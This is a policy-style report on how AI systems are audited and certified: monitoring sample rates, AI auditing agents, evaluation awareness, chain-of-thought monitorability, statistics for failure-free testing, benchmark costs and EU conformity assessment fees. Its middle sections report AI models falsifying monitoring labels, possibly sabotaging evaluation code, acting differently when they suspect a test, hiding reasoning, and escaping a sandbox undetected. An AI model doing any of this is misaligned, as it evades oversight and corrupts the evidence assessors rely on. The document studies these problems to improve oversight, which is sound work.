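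Companies also screen the everyday use of their models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. According to a blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses AI monitors to check samples of its internal traffic. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning that common types of agent produce. Another checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers.

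Fifty cases is a manageable workload for a small team, but at such low sampling rates the monitors can reasonably find habits and will probably miss a rare, serious act. At a rate of 0.2%, a single bad transcript has a 1-in-500 chance of being sampled. If the same behaviour occurs in 1,000 transcripts, the chance of sampling at least one is about 86%. At a rate of 0.02%, that chance is only 18%.

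### AI agents as auditors

Monitors can find problems only in transcripts that already exist. In late 2025, Anthropic released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, that create new transcripts. In Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditing agent acts it out with the model under test over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the model calls. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the transcript for a range of worrying behaviours. Bloom tests for a single behaviour, such as flattery. Its AI agents invent situations that might provoke the behaviour, run them and estimate how often it appears.

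Tools that use an AI to play the user save a great deal of human effort, since a person would otherwise have to write each conversation. They also let an assessor explore situations that nobody had thought to put in a fixed test. But an invented situation can be implausible, and the model being tested may notice that it is talking to another AI.

Anthropic's more recent audits also use information from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an investigating agent that reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state, and a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10. The tools require white-box access, so an outside assessor with only the public product couldn't repeat these audits.

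Assessors can also automate the grading of ordinary conversations. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models each write a new final answer to every conversation. It then used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers, about half a million in total, for 19 categories of bad behaviour. A team of people could carefully read only a small fraction of that number.

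As AI models take over more of this work, the assessor also has to worry about whether those models are trustworthy. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug their own evaluation software, which would give a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) an opportunity to sabotage the tests. Anthropic's alignment blog lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers falsified labels in AI monitoring. These demonstrations don't show how often graders do this in practice, but they are a good reason to have people re-mark a random sample of the grader's decisions and to use a grader from a different developer than the model under test.

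### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it is now very common. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

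A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic's own audits use a stricter measure, counting only cases in which the model internally treats the situation as a test and this shapes a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, readers can't tell whether the published safety results are too favourable or too harsh.

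A study of OpenAI's evaluations suggests that they can be too harsh. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent what the evaluation was for changed the results greatly, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions, while telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

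For example, an agent might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. If this explanation is right, assessors could improve their tests by making the purpose of each task clearer. But the study doesn't rule out the more dangerous case, a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. To find out whether a particular model behaves better or worse in tests than in real use, an assessor has to compare the two. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track this difference directly.

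*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a related method that uses real conversations instead of artificial tasks. The developer takes conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. Because the conversations came from real users, the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. The method is harder for outside assessors to use because the developer owns the conversations. They could use public collections such as WildChat instead, but OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not bring out the failures that occur in current private use.

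### Monitors that see less

Assessors get much of what they know about a model's motives from its chain of thought. If a coding agent writes "the test can't pass, so I'll delete it", a monitor can flag the plan before anyone has to work out what happened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked several of the properties that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than the AISI team had expected.

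One of those properties is that a model has to write its reasoning down to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't have figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

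AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped without setting off an alarm in about 16%. Those undetected escapes were 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards.

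Automated monitoring can still be useful despite these results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core means of stopping an agent before it does harm, and they work best when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the results do mean that an assessor can't apply last year's error rates to this year's models. If a certificate relies on a monitor, someone has to retest the monitor whenever the model changes.

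### Whether AI can judge a safety argument

So far the grader has had a fairly clear question to answer, such as whether a message misled the user. An assessor of a frontier developer also has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is convincing and whether the company chose the right experiments to support it. Questions like these have no answer key, so researchers compare models' judgments with those of experienced people.

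In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs in which the researchers judged one proposal clearly better.

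The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

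The gap may be narrower than it looks. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. The human figure is also an estimate. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

TASTE is indirect evidence about certification, since it concerns research proposals rather than safety cases, and its "right" answers are only what experienced people preferred. It is still a reason not to let a model decide whether a safety case is good enough. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. After discussion, it rose to 68% for the judgements they were strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about substance, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Two human assessors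 who compare notes would probably catch some of each other's mistakes, so it may be worth paying for a second reader on the hardest questions.

### Which checks to automate

Repeated tests are the best candidates for automation. Once the assessor has written the 500 coding jobs and checked the grader, running them again after an update takes little human time, though someone still has to pay the model fees and review the flagged cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can reproduce them.

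Even an imperfect grader can be good at detecting drift in a certified system. Suppose an update raises the number of bad transcripts from 50 to 150. The grader from the first example would flag about 332 transcripts instead of 244. It would still miss one bad transcript in ten, but the rise would be large enough to prompt an investigation. The comparison works only if the assessor uses the same version of the grader and the same tasks each time, and the tasks stay secret.

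Software is also well suited to checking records. A human auditor might sample ten releases, but a program can check all of them and list those with a missing or late approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company considers some records too sensitive to share, an AI system could read them and give the auditor a summary. The auditor would then need to check that the summary left out nothing important, for example by reading a few of the originals on the company's premises.

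People still have to choose the criteria, such as which fairness rule a hiring model must pass, and answer to those affected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of just confirming the ones a company selected. If a company writes both the tasks and the grader's instructions, it can get a good result from an automated test even if the test is run honestly.

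Safety cases also need human judges for now, though AI can help them. A model can check whether each cited result exists and list the steps that lack evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may find real errors, but it can't replace an independent opinion because the company trained the model.

Interviews are the hardest part of the checking to automate. An interviewer has to notice when someone hesitates, ask a follow-up question and persuade the person that it is safe to answer.

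## How many tests are enough, and what do they cost to run?

Software can repeat a test thousands of times with little human help, so an assessor has to decide how many runs are enough. That number depends on the failure rate being certified. To show that an AI agent fails on fewer than one task in 100, an assessor needs about 300 runs without a failure. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At 2026 prices for a demanding task, the 300 runs cost a few thousand dollars and the three million cost tens of millions.

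### Counting failure-free runs

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks. It succeeds on any one task with probability 1 − p, so it succeeds on n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants n to be large enough that an agent with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

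When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3/p.

The table uses $14 as a realistic price per run, based on *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, coding agents were shown videos of robots and people handling objects and had to build working simulations of the scenes. Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $14.03 per attempt, and Claude Opus 5 cost $13.83.

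| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free runs needed | Cost at $14 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | about $4,200 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $42,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $420,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about $4.2 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about $42 million |

The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the test is, not how reliable a particular agent is. If twenty developers each submitted an agent that had a 1% chance of failing each run, about one of the twenty would get through 299 runs without a failure.

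### When a run fails

If one of the 299 runs fails, the assessor can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. To support the original 1% claim with one failure, the assessor needs 473 runs, which cost about $6,600. With two failures, the assessor needs 628 runs. For the one-in-a-million claim, one failure raises the requirement from 3.0 million runs to 4.7 million, and the cost to about $66 million.

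Planning for the larger number of runs from the start can be worthwhile. An agent that fails on one task in 1,000 is ten times better than the 1-in-100 standard requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs and being rejected. With 473 runs and one failure allowed, the agent's chance of rejection falls to 8%.

The assessor has to choose the plan before testing begins. An assessor who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has given the agent a second chance. An agent that fails on exactly one task in 100 would pass this combined test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

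Rejecting a bad system costs much less than approving a good one. An agent that fails on one task in ten will, on average, first fail on the tenth run, after $140 in model fees. If the plan allows no failures, the assessor can stop testing at that point.

### What the formula assumes

The tests have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, because they give it different inputs. A coding agent that passes 299 tests on small websites may fail much more often on banking software. The assessor can draw test tasks at random from records of real use, but then the result applies only to customers like those in the records.

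The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the assessor runs each of 15 tasks 20 times, for a total of 300 runs. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the assessor has only 15 independent results. Fifteen successes support a claim that the failure rate is below about 18%, while 300 independent successes would support a claim that it is below about 1%. Most real cases fall in between, because repeats reveal some variation.

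The system must stay the same throughout testing. Suppose the agent fails on run 250 and the developer retrains it to fix the problem. The safest course is to discard the 249 successes and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make the program.

Finally, the formula assumes that the assessor notices every failure. If an AI grader misses one failure in ten, the 299 runs become 332.

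None of this holds when someone is trying to make the system fail. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions whenever a message contains a certain phrase, which ordinary users write once in ten million messages. Three million tests drawn from ordinary use would have a 74% chance of missing it. The assessor could truthfully report a failure rate below one in a million, but an attacker who knew the phrase could make the chatbot fail every time.

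More random tests don't solve this problem, because the attacker doesn't choose messages at random. For claims about attackers, an assessor can instead report how hard skilled people tried to break the system, what tools and access they had, and what they found. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA (1993), considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

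Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could get there faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find common faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

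A requirement can be reasonable even if nobody can test it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as proof, which a later section covers.

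AI agents are easier to copy than flight computers, so many tests can run at once. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Fable 5.1 took an average of 37.5 minutes per attempt. At that rate, three million attempts in a row would take about 214 years, but 10,000 copies could finish them in about eight days. For a claim of one in a million, money and a supply of realistic tasks are therefore bigger obstacles than time.

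### What Waymo's mileage can show

Self-driving cars are the best-known case where a company has enough real use to test the formula's predictions. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula above the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

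That is the best case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, because the estimate would need about 96 deaths. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, as measured by deaths and injuries, before release.

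Waymo has since driven about the best-case distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. This is strong evidence about injuries because they are common enough to count. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over that distance, so chance is unlikely to explain an 82% drop.

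The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. Even if there had been none, the formula would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. One death would raise that limit to about 1.8.

The record also doesn't cover every kind of driving equally. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune. Waymo said nobody was hurt. A system can do very well on average and still handle an unusual situation badly. The comparison also depends on which human drivers Waymo counted as comparable, and the software changed over the several years of driving. Finally, Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so a regulator can't use this method to decide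 whether to allow the first passenger.

### What a run costs in 2026

The $14 price is one example from a very wide range. Measured costs depend on task length, the model, and the software that lets the model act as an agent.

Some tests are cheap. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports costs for 300 web tasks ranging from $166 with GPT-6.1 Sol to about $800 with Claude Opus 4.7 in a different agent program. The AI grader added less than $4 for the coding agents in that evaluation. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) covers 145 tasks in which agents create 3D objects and worlds. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected prices from a public leaderboard, including prices for GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants.

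*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest costs. It gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing an experiment. One pass through the tasks cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra.

The last column below applies these prices to the 299 runs from the first table.

| Test | Cheapest model, per run | Most expensive model, per run | 299 runs |
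|---|---|---|---|
| *WebArena-Pro* | GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.55 | Claude Opus 4.7, $2.67 | $165 to $800 |
| GAIA, from Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5, $0.74 | Claude 5, $7.91 | $220 to $2,400 |
| Simulations, from Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.23 | Claude Fable 5.1, $14.03 | $70 to $4,200 |
| *Frontier3DBench* | Luna, $0.27 | Opus, $21.17 | $80 to $6,300 |
| Three-hour tasks, from Li and colleagues | Hunyuan hy4, $3.71 | GPT-6 Astra, $397.16 | $1,100 to $119,000 |

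These costs aren't strictly comparable. The *WebArena-Pro* figures exclude hosting, and those from *Frontier3DBench* cover only the final successful attempt at each task. Li and colleagues used list prices without the discount that providers give when a model reprocesses recent text, so their figures are probably too high. After applying this discount, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) put the cost of one evaluation at $41.76, compared with the published figure of $489.29.

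A model that costs more to run doesn't always score higher. On *Frontier3DBench*, Sol scored 66 at about $1 per task, while Opus scored 62 at about $21. A customer can choose Sol, but an assessor certifying Opus has to pay the higher price.

It can also cost more to show that a model lacks an ability, such as a dangerous one, than to show that it has it. In the three-hour tests, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it didn't. An agent that succeeds stops early, while one that is failing often continues until time runs out.

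Cutting the time or money available can make a model look less capable than it is. Among the successful three-hour runs, 42% solved the task after the first hour. Hunyuan hy4 ranked fourth with three hours and would have ranked ninth with one. In the hacking tests from the previous section, Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with a cap of $2.10. A certificate that reports what a model failed to do should therefore state how much time and money the assessor allowed.

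### Cheaper tests and their errors

Assessors can save money by stopping individual runs early or by using fewer tasks. Both methods work well for comparing models but less well for showing that failures are rare.

Shi and colleagues describe a run in which an agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and then kept testing it until step 45. An observer could have stopped the run about halfway and recorded the same result. To do this automatically, the researchers trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The software applies both classifiers after each step, and if either prediction has high enough confidence, it stops the run and records that prediction.

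Across three benchmarks, stopping runs early cut the number of steps by 13% to 26%, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. Each agent's score changed by only one or two percentage points on average, partly because wrong predictions of success and of failure can cancel out. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the method stopped about 35% of runs and was right about 95% of those. About 1.75% of all results were therefore wrong, which is too many for an assessor trying to show a failure rate below 1%. Early stopping could also hide bad behaviour late in a run, such as an agent lying about its work in its last message.

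*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) instead drops whole tasks, keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that almost every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the agents' ranking. Predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable, especially when the agents ran in unfamiliar software.

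That is a serious limitation for certification, because a standard usually sets a pass mark, and a system's rank doesn't show whether it meets that mark. The 30–70% rule would also remove most of a good safety test. If competent agents fail on only one task in 1,000, there may be no tasks in that range.

For a company choosing between agents, the savings can be larger. Srinivasan and Menzies tested a method called successive halving, which gives every candidate a small share of the budget, drops the worse half and repeats. On one set of software repair tasks, it usually found an affordable agent whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one, for 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate on every task. The method did less well when the researchers didn't know each task's cost in advance.

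"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak standard when there are few tasks. In the same data, an agent that cost $34 scored 14.6 percentage points below one that cost $171, but 48 tasks were too few to show that the difference was real. Using only medium-difficulty tasks also made the agents look about 20% cheaper than they were on the full set.

The cheap methods are a sensible first step. An assessor might run a small set of tasks after each minor update to look for a large change, then pay for the full test before issuing or renewing a certificate. Ndzomga similarly recommends keeping full evaluations for starting a benchmark, checking for drift and major changes in ability.

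### Falling prices and longer tasks

The cost of using AI is falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cost of the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of a fixed set of coding tasks fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months.

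If the $14 run became 13 times cheaper each year, the three million runs would cost about $3.2 million after one year and $250,000 after two. But these price trends usually follow whichever model is the cheapest to reach a given score, and an assessor can't certify an older, more expensive model by testing a cheaper new one. The savings go mainly to developers who switch to the cheaper model, which needs its own tests.

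Tests of the most capable models also need longer tasks, because a test can't show a model's limits if the model passes every task. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that leading agents complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about 7.1-fold a year. Length is the time a skilled person would need. The data end with models released in April 2026, so they don't show how quickly the limit has risen since.

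Suppose an agent's running time grows as fast as the length of the tasks, and that its cost at fixed prices rises in proportion. A year later, the $14 run would take 7.1 times as long, but each unit of work would cost one-thirteenth as much, so the run would cost about $7.60.

But the cost of a run grows faster than its length, because an agent usually rereads a growing history at each step. Li and colleagues estimate that the first of the three hours accounted for 18% of spending and the last for 51%, so tripling the time multiplied the cost by about 5.6. If the same pattern held for longer tasks, a task 7.1 times as long would cost about 21 times as much, and the $14 run would cost about $23 a year later despite the fall in prices. The discount for rereading text would reduce that figure, so it isn't clear whether a frontier test will become cheaper or more expensive. A fixed test for an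 ordinary product, such as a customer-service chatbot, should become much cheaper.

### The cost of people

Testing budgets include human work when people write the tests, set a standard for comparison, attack the system or take part in trials, and this work doesn't become 13 times cheaper each year.

A human baseline, the result people achieve on the same tasks, makes an AI score easier to interpret. In the video tests by Tang and colleagues, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks, while simulations that people helped to build succeeded 58.8% of the time. The tasks were hard, but the agent was well short of what was possible. Twelve people also made 243 judgments about which simulations looked most faithful.

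Human baselines cost more as tasks get longer. Suppose three experts each spend an eight-hour working day on each of the 77 three-hour tasks, at an invented rate of $100 an hour. Their 1,848 hours of work would cost about $185,000, six times the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the whole set. The same baseline can be reused for later models until the tasks leak or become too easy.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) avoided paying for new baselines in *ResearchGym* by building tests from published AI research. They removed each paper's new method from its code, asked an agent to devise a better method than the older ones that remained, and compared its result with the paper's. Each run has a budget of $10 to $20. People still had to choose five papers from 90 shortlisted by an AI model, clean up the code and check that it gave no hint of the answer. The published result is also an imperfect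 baseline, because it shows what experts eventually achieved but not how often another expert would succeed in the same time.

Red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a system fail, takes a less predictable amount of skilled time. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, described earlier, took one staff member three weeks. The assessor can set the number of weeks in advance but can't calculate how many are enough, for the same reason that random tests don't cover attackers.

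Trials with human participants are even slower, but they can show whether AI helps people do something dangerous, which tests of the model alone can't. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

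Such a result can't rule out a modest effect. Suppose a trial has two groups of 76 people, and 20% of those without AI succeed. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the success rate to about 40%. Detecting a rise to 30% with the same reliability would require about 290 people in each group, all of whom need training, supervision and laboratory time. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, developers had released more capable models than those in their trial.

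## What does an audit or a certificate cost the company being assessed?

A frontier developer might pay several hundred thousand dollars for a short outside audit and several million a year for the deepest kind. The maker of a single ordinary AI product would pay far less, perhaps €27,000 to €47,000 in the first year at one European assessor's published rates. The company's own staff also have to prepare the evidence, and a small firm that has never documented how it designs, tests and corrects its products can spend several times more on that preparation than on the assessment.

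### Prices for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for their four assurance levels, which run from a few weeks of limited checks (AAL-1) to continuous verification of a company that may be trying to cheat (AAL-4). An AAL-1 audit could cost around $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". They considered AAL-4 infeasible when they published the estimates in January 2026, so its price is hypothetical.

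Real contracts would be better evidence, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give assessors access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Staff time gives a rough check on the lower estimates. Four auditors working for ten weeks (200 working days in total) would cost $400,000 at an invented rate of $2,000 a day, which is within the AAL-1 range. METR's six-person team at Anthropic would cost $1.8 million a year if it worked there full time, at an invented $300,000 a year per person for salary and overheads. That fits the estimate of "$1 million or more" for AAL-2.

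Model fees could raise the total. In the previous section, 299 runs of a three-hour task with GPT-6 Astra, used to test one claim about one model, cost about $119,000, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the AAL-1 estimate. An auditor can avoid this expense if the developer provides free access.

An AAL-1 audit is the cheapest, but it may become expensive to repeat because it covers one system and goes out of date quickly. A developer that bought a new one for each of four major releases a year would spend $1.2 million to $2.4 million. That is more than the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, which looks at the company more broadly.

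Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable infrastructure to lower these costs, but they add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings. The higher levels also take up more of the company's time, since its engineers have to answer questions, find logs and set up secure access.

### The EU's two routes

Most companies that need a formal assessment don't build frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems before they go on sale. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under existing product law. It can also be high-risk because it is meant for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure.

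The two basic routes are internal control, in which the company does its own checking, and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to do the checking. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43* page and the 2026 amendments to the Act.

| Type of high-risk system | Route | Is an outside assessor necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure and other listed uses except biometrics | Internal control | No |
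| Biometrics, if the company fully applies the EU's harmonised standards | The company chooses either route | No |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the company applies only part of them | Notified body | Yes |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the existing product law | Often, though some product laws let a manufacturer that follows all the relevant standards assess itself |

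The Commission can move hiring and the other uses in the first row to the notified-body route, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the company's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. If the company later makes a substantial modification, the AI system needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes don't count as substantial if the company described them in its original documentation. A developer that plans its updates carefully can therefore avoid some repeat fees.

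### Dates, standards and available assessors

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

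One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards aren't ready. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and the rest are still in development.

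If the rules applied today, a company selling face-recognition software would have to pay a notified body. It couldn't choose internal control, because the standards required for that option don't exist.

The company might also have trouble finding a notified body. BSI was still working towards designation under the AI Act in October 2025. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, after the EU and its member countries adopt the necessary legislation. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the products, and Team-NB warns of bottlenecks. Its members would do the assessments, so they have an interest in an easier timetable, but the warning is plausible. These accounts suggest that few notified bodies are ready, though they don't include a total for the EU.

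The 2026 amendments partly solve this problem. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI inside them if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB thinks its members may need a completely new designation, whereas the amendments provide for a single application and a unified procedure.

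### A sample bill

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists the prices it plans to charge as a notified body. A day spent on the quality management system costs €2,390. A day spent on the technical documentation, which can include the data and the model, costs €4,356, with a minimum of three days.

This example uses a company with one office and one face-recognition product. The numbers of days are invented because BSI sets them separately for each client.

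| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | One to ten sites | €6,535 |
| Quality management system | 5 days at €2,390 | €11,950 |
| Technical documentation, data and model | 6 days at €4,356 | €26,136 |
| Annual management fee | Lowest tier, full year | €2,720 |
| **Total for the first year** | | **€47,341** |

With only two days on the quality system and the minimum three on the documentation, the total would be €27,103. BSI gives discounts of 20% to micro firms, 15% to small firms and 10% to medium-sized ones.

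Disorganised companies pay more because their assessments take longer. BSI lists incomplete documentation and requests for further evidence among the reasons for longer assessments, and four extra days would add €17,424. Companies can also pay for a dedicated review, which makes the schedule more predictable. A dedicated review costs €10,925 a day instead of €4,356, so six days would cost €65,550 instead of €26,136.

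Later years are cheaper if the product stays the same. Two days of surveillance and the annual fee would together cost €7,500. If a substantial modification then required three more days on the documentation and a new certificate, the company would pay another €14,156. Reassessment could soon cost more than the original certificate for a product that changes substantially every few months.

### The company's own preparation

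BSI's fees do not cover building the quality management system, testing the product or writing the documentation. The best-known estimates of those costs date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and they caused a long argument.

The Commission's proposal and its impact assessment based their estimates on a typical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Compliance would add an estimated €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500.

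Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated much higher costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which the Commission had ordered for the impact assessment. They calculated that meeting five groups of requirements would cost a developer €29,277 per system, or about 17% of the €170,000. The largest items were accuracy and robustness, at €10,733, and human oversight, at €7,764. The Commission arrived at a lower figure partly because it assumed that developers would do some of this work even without a law. It also counted human oversight separately, as a cost to the system's users.

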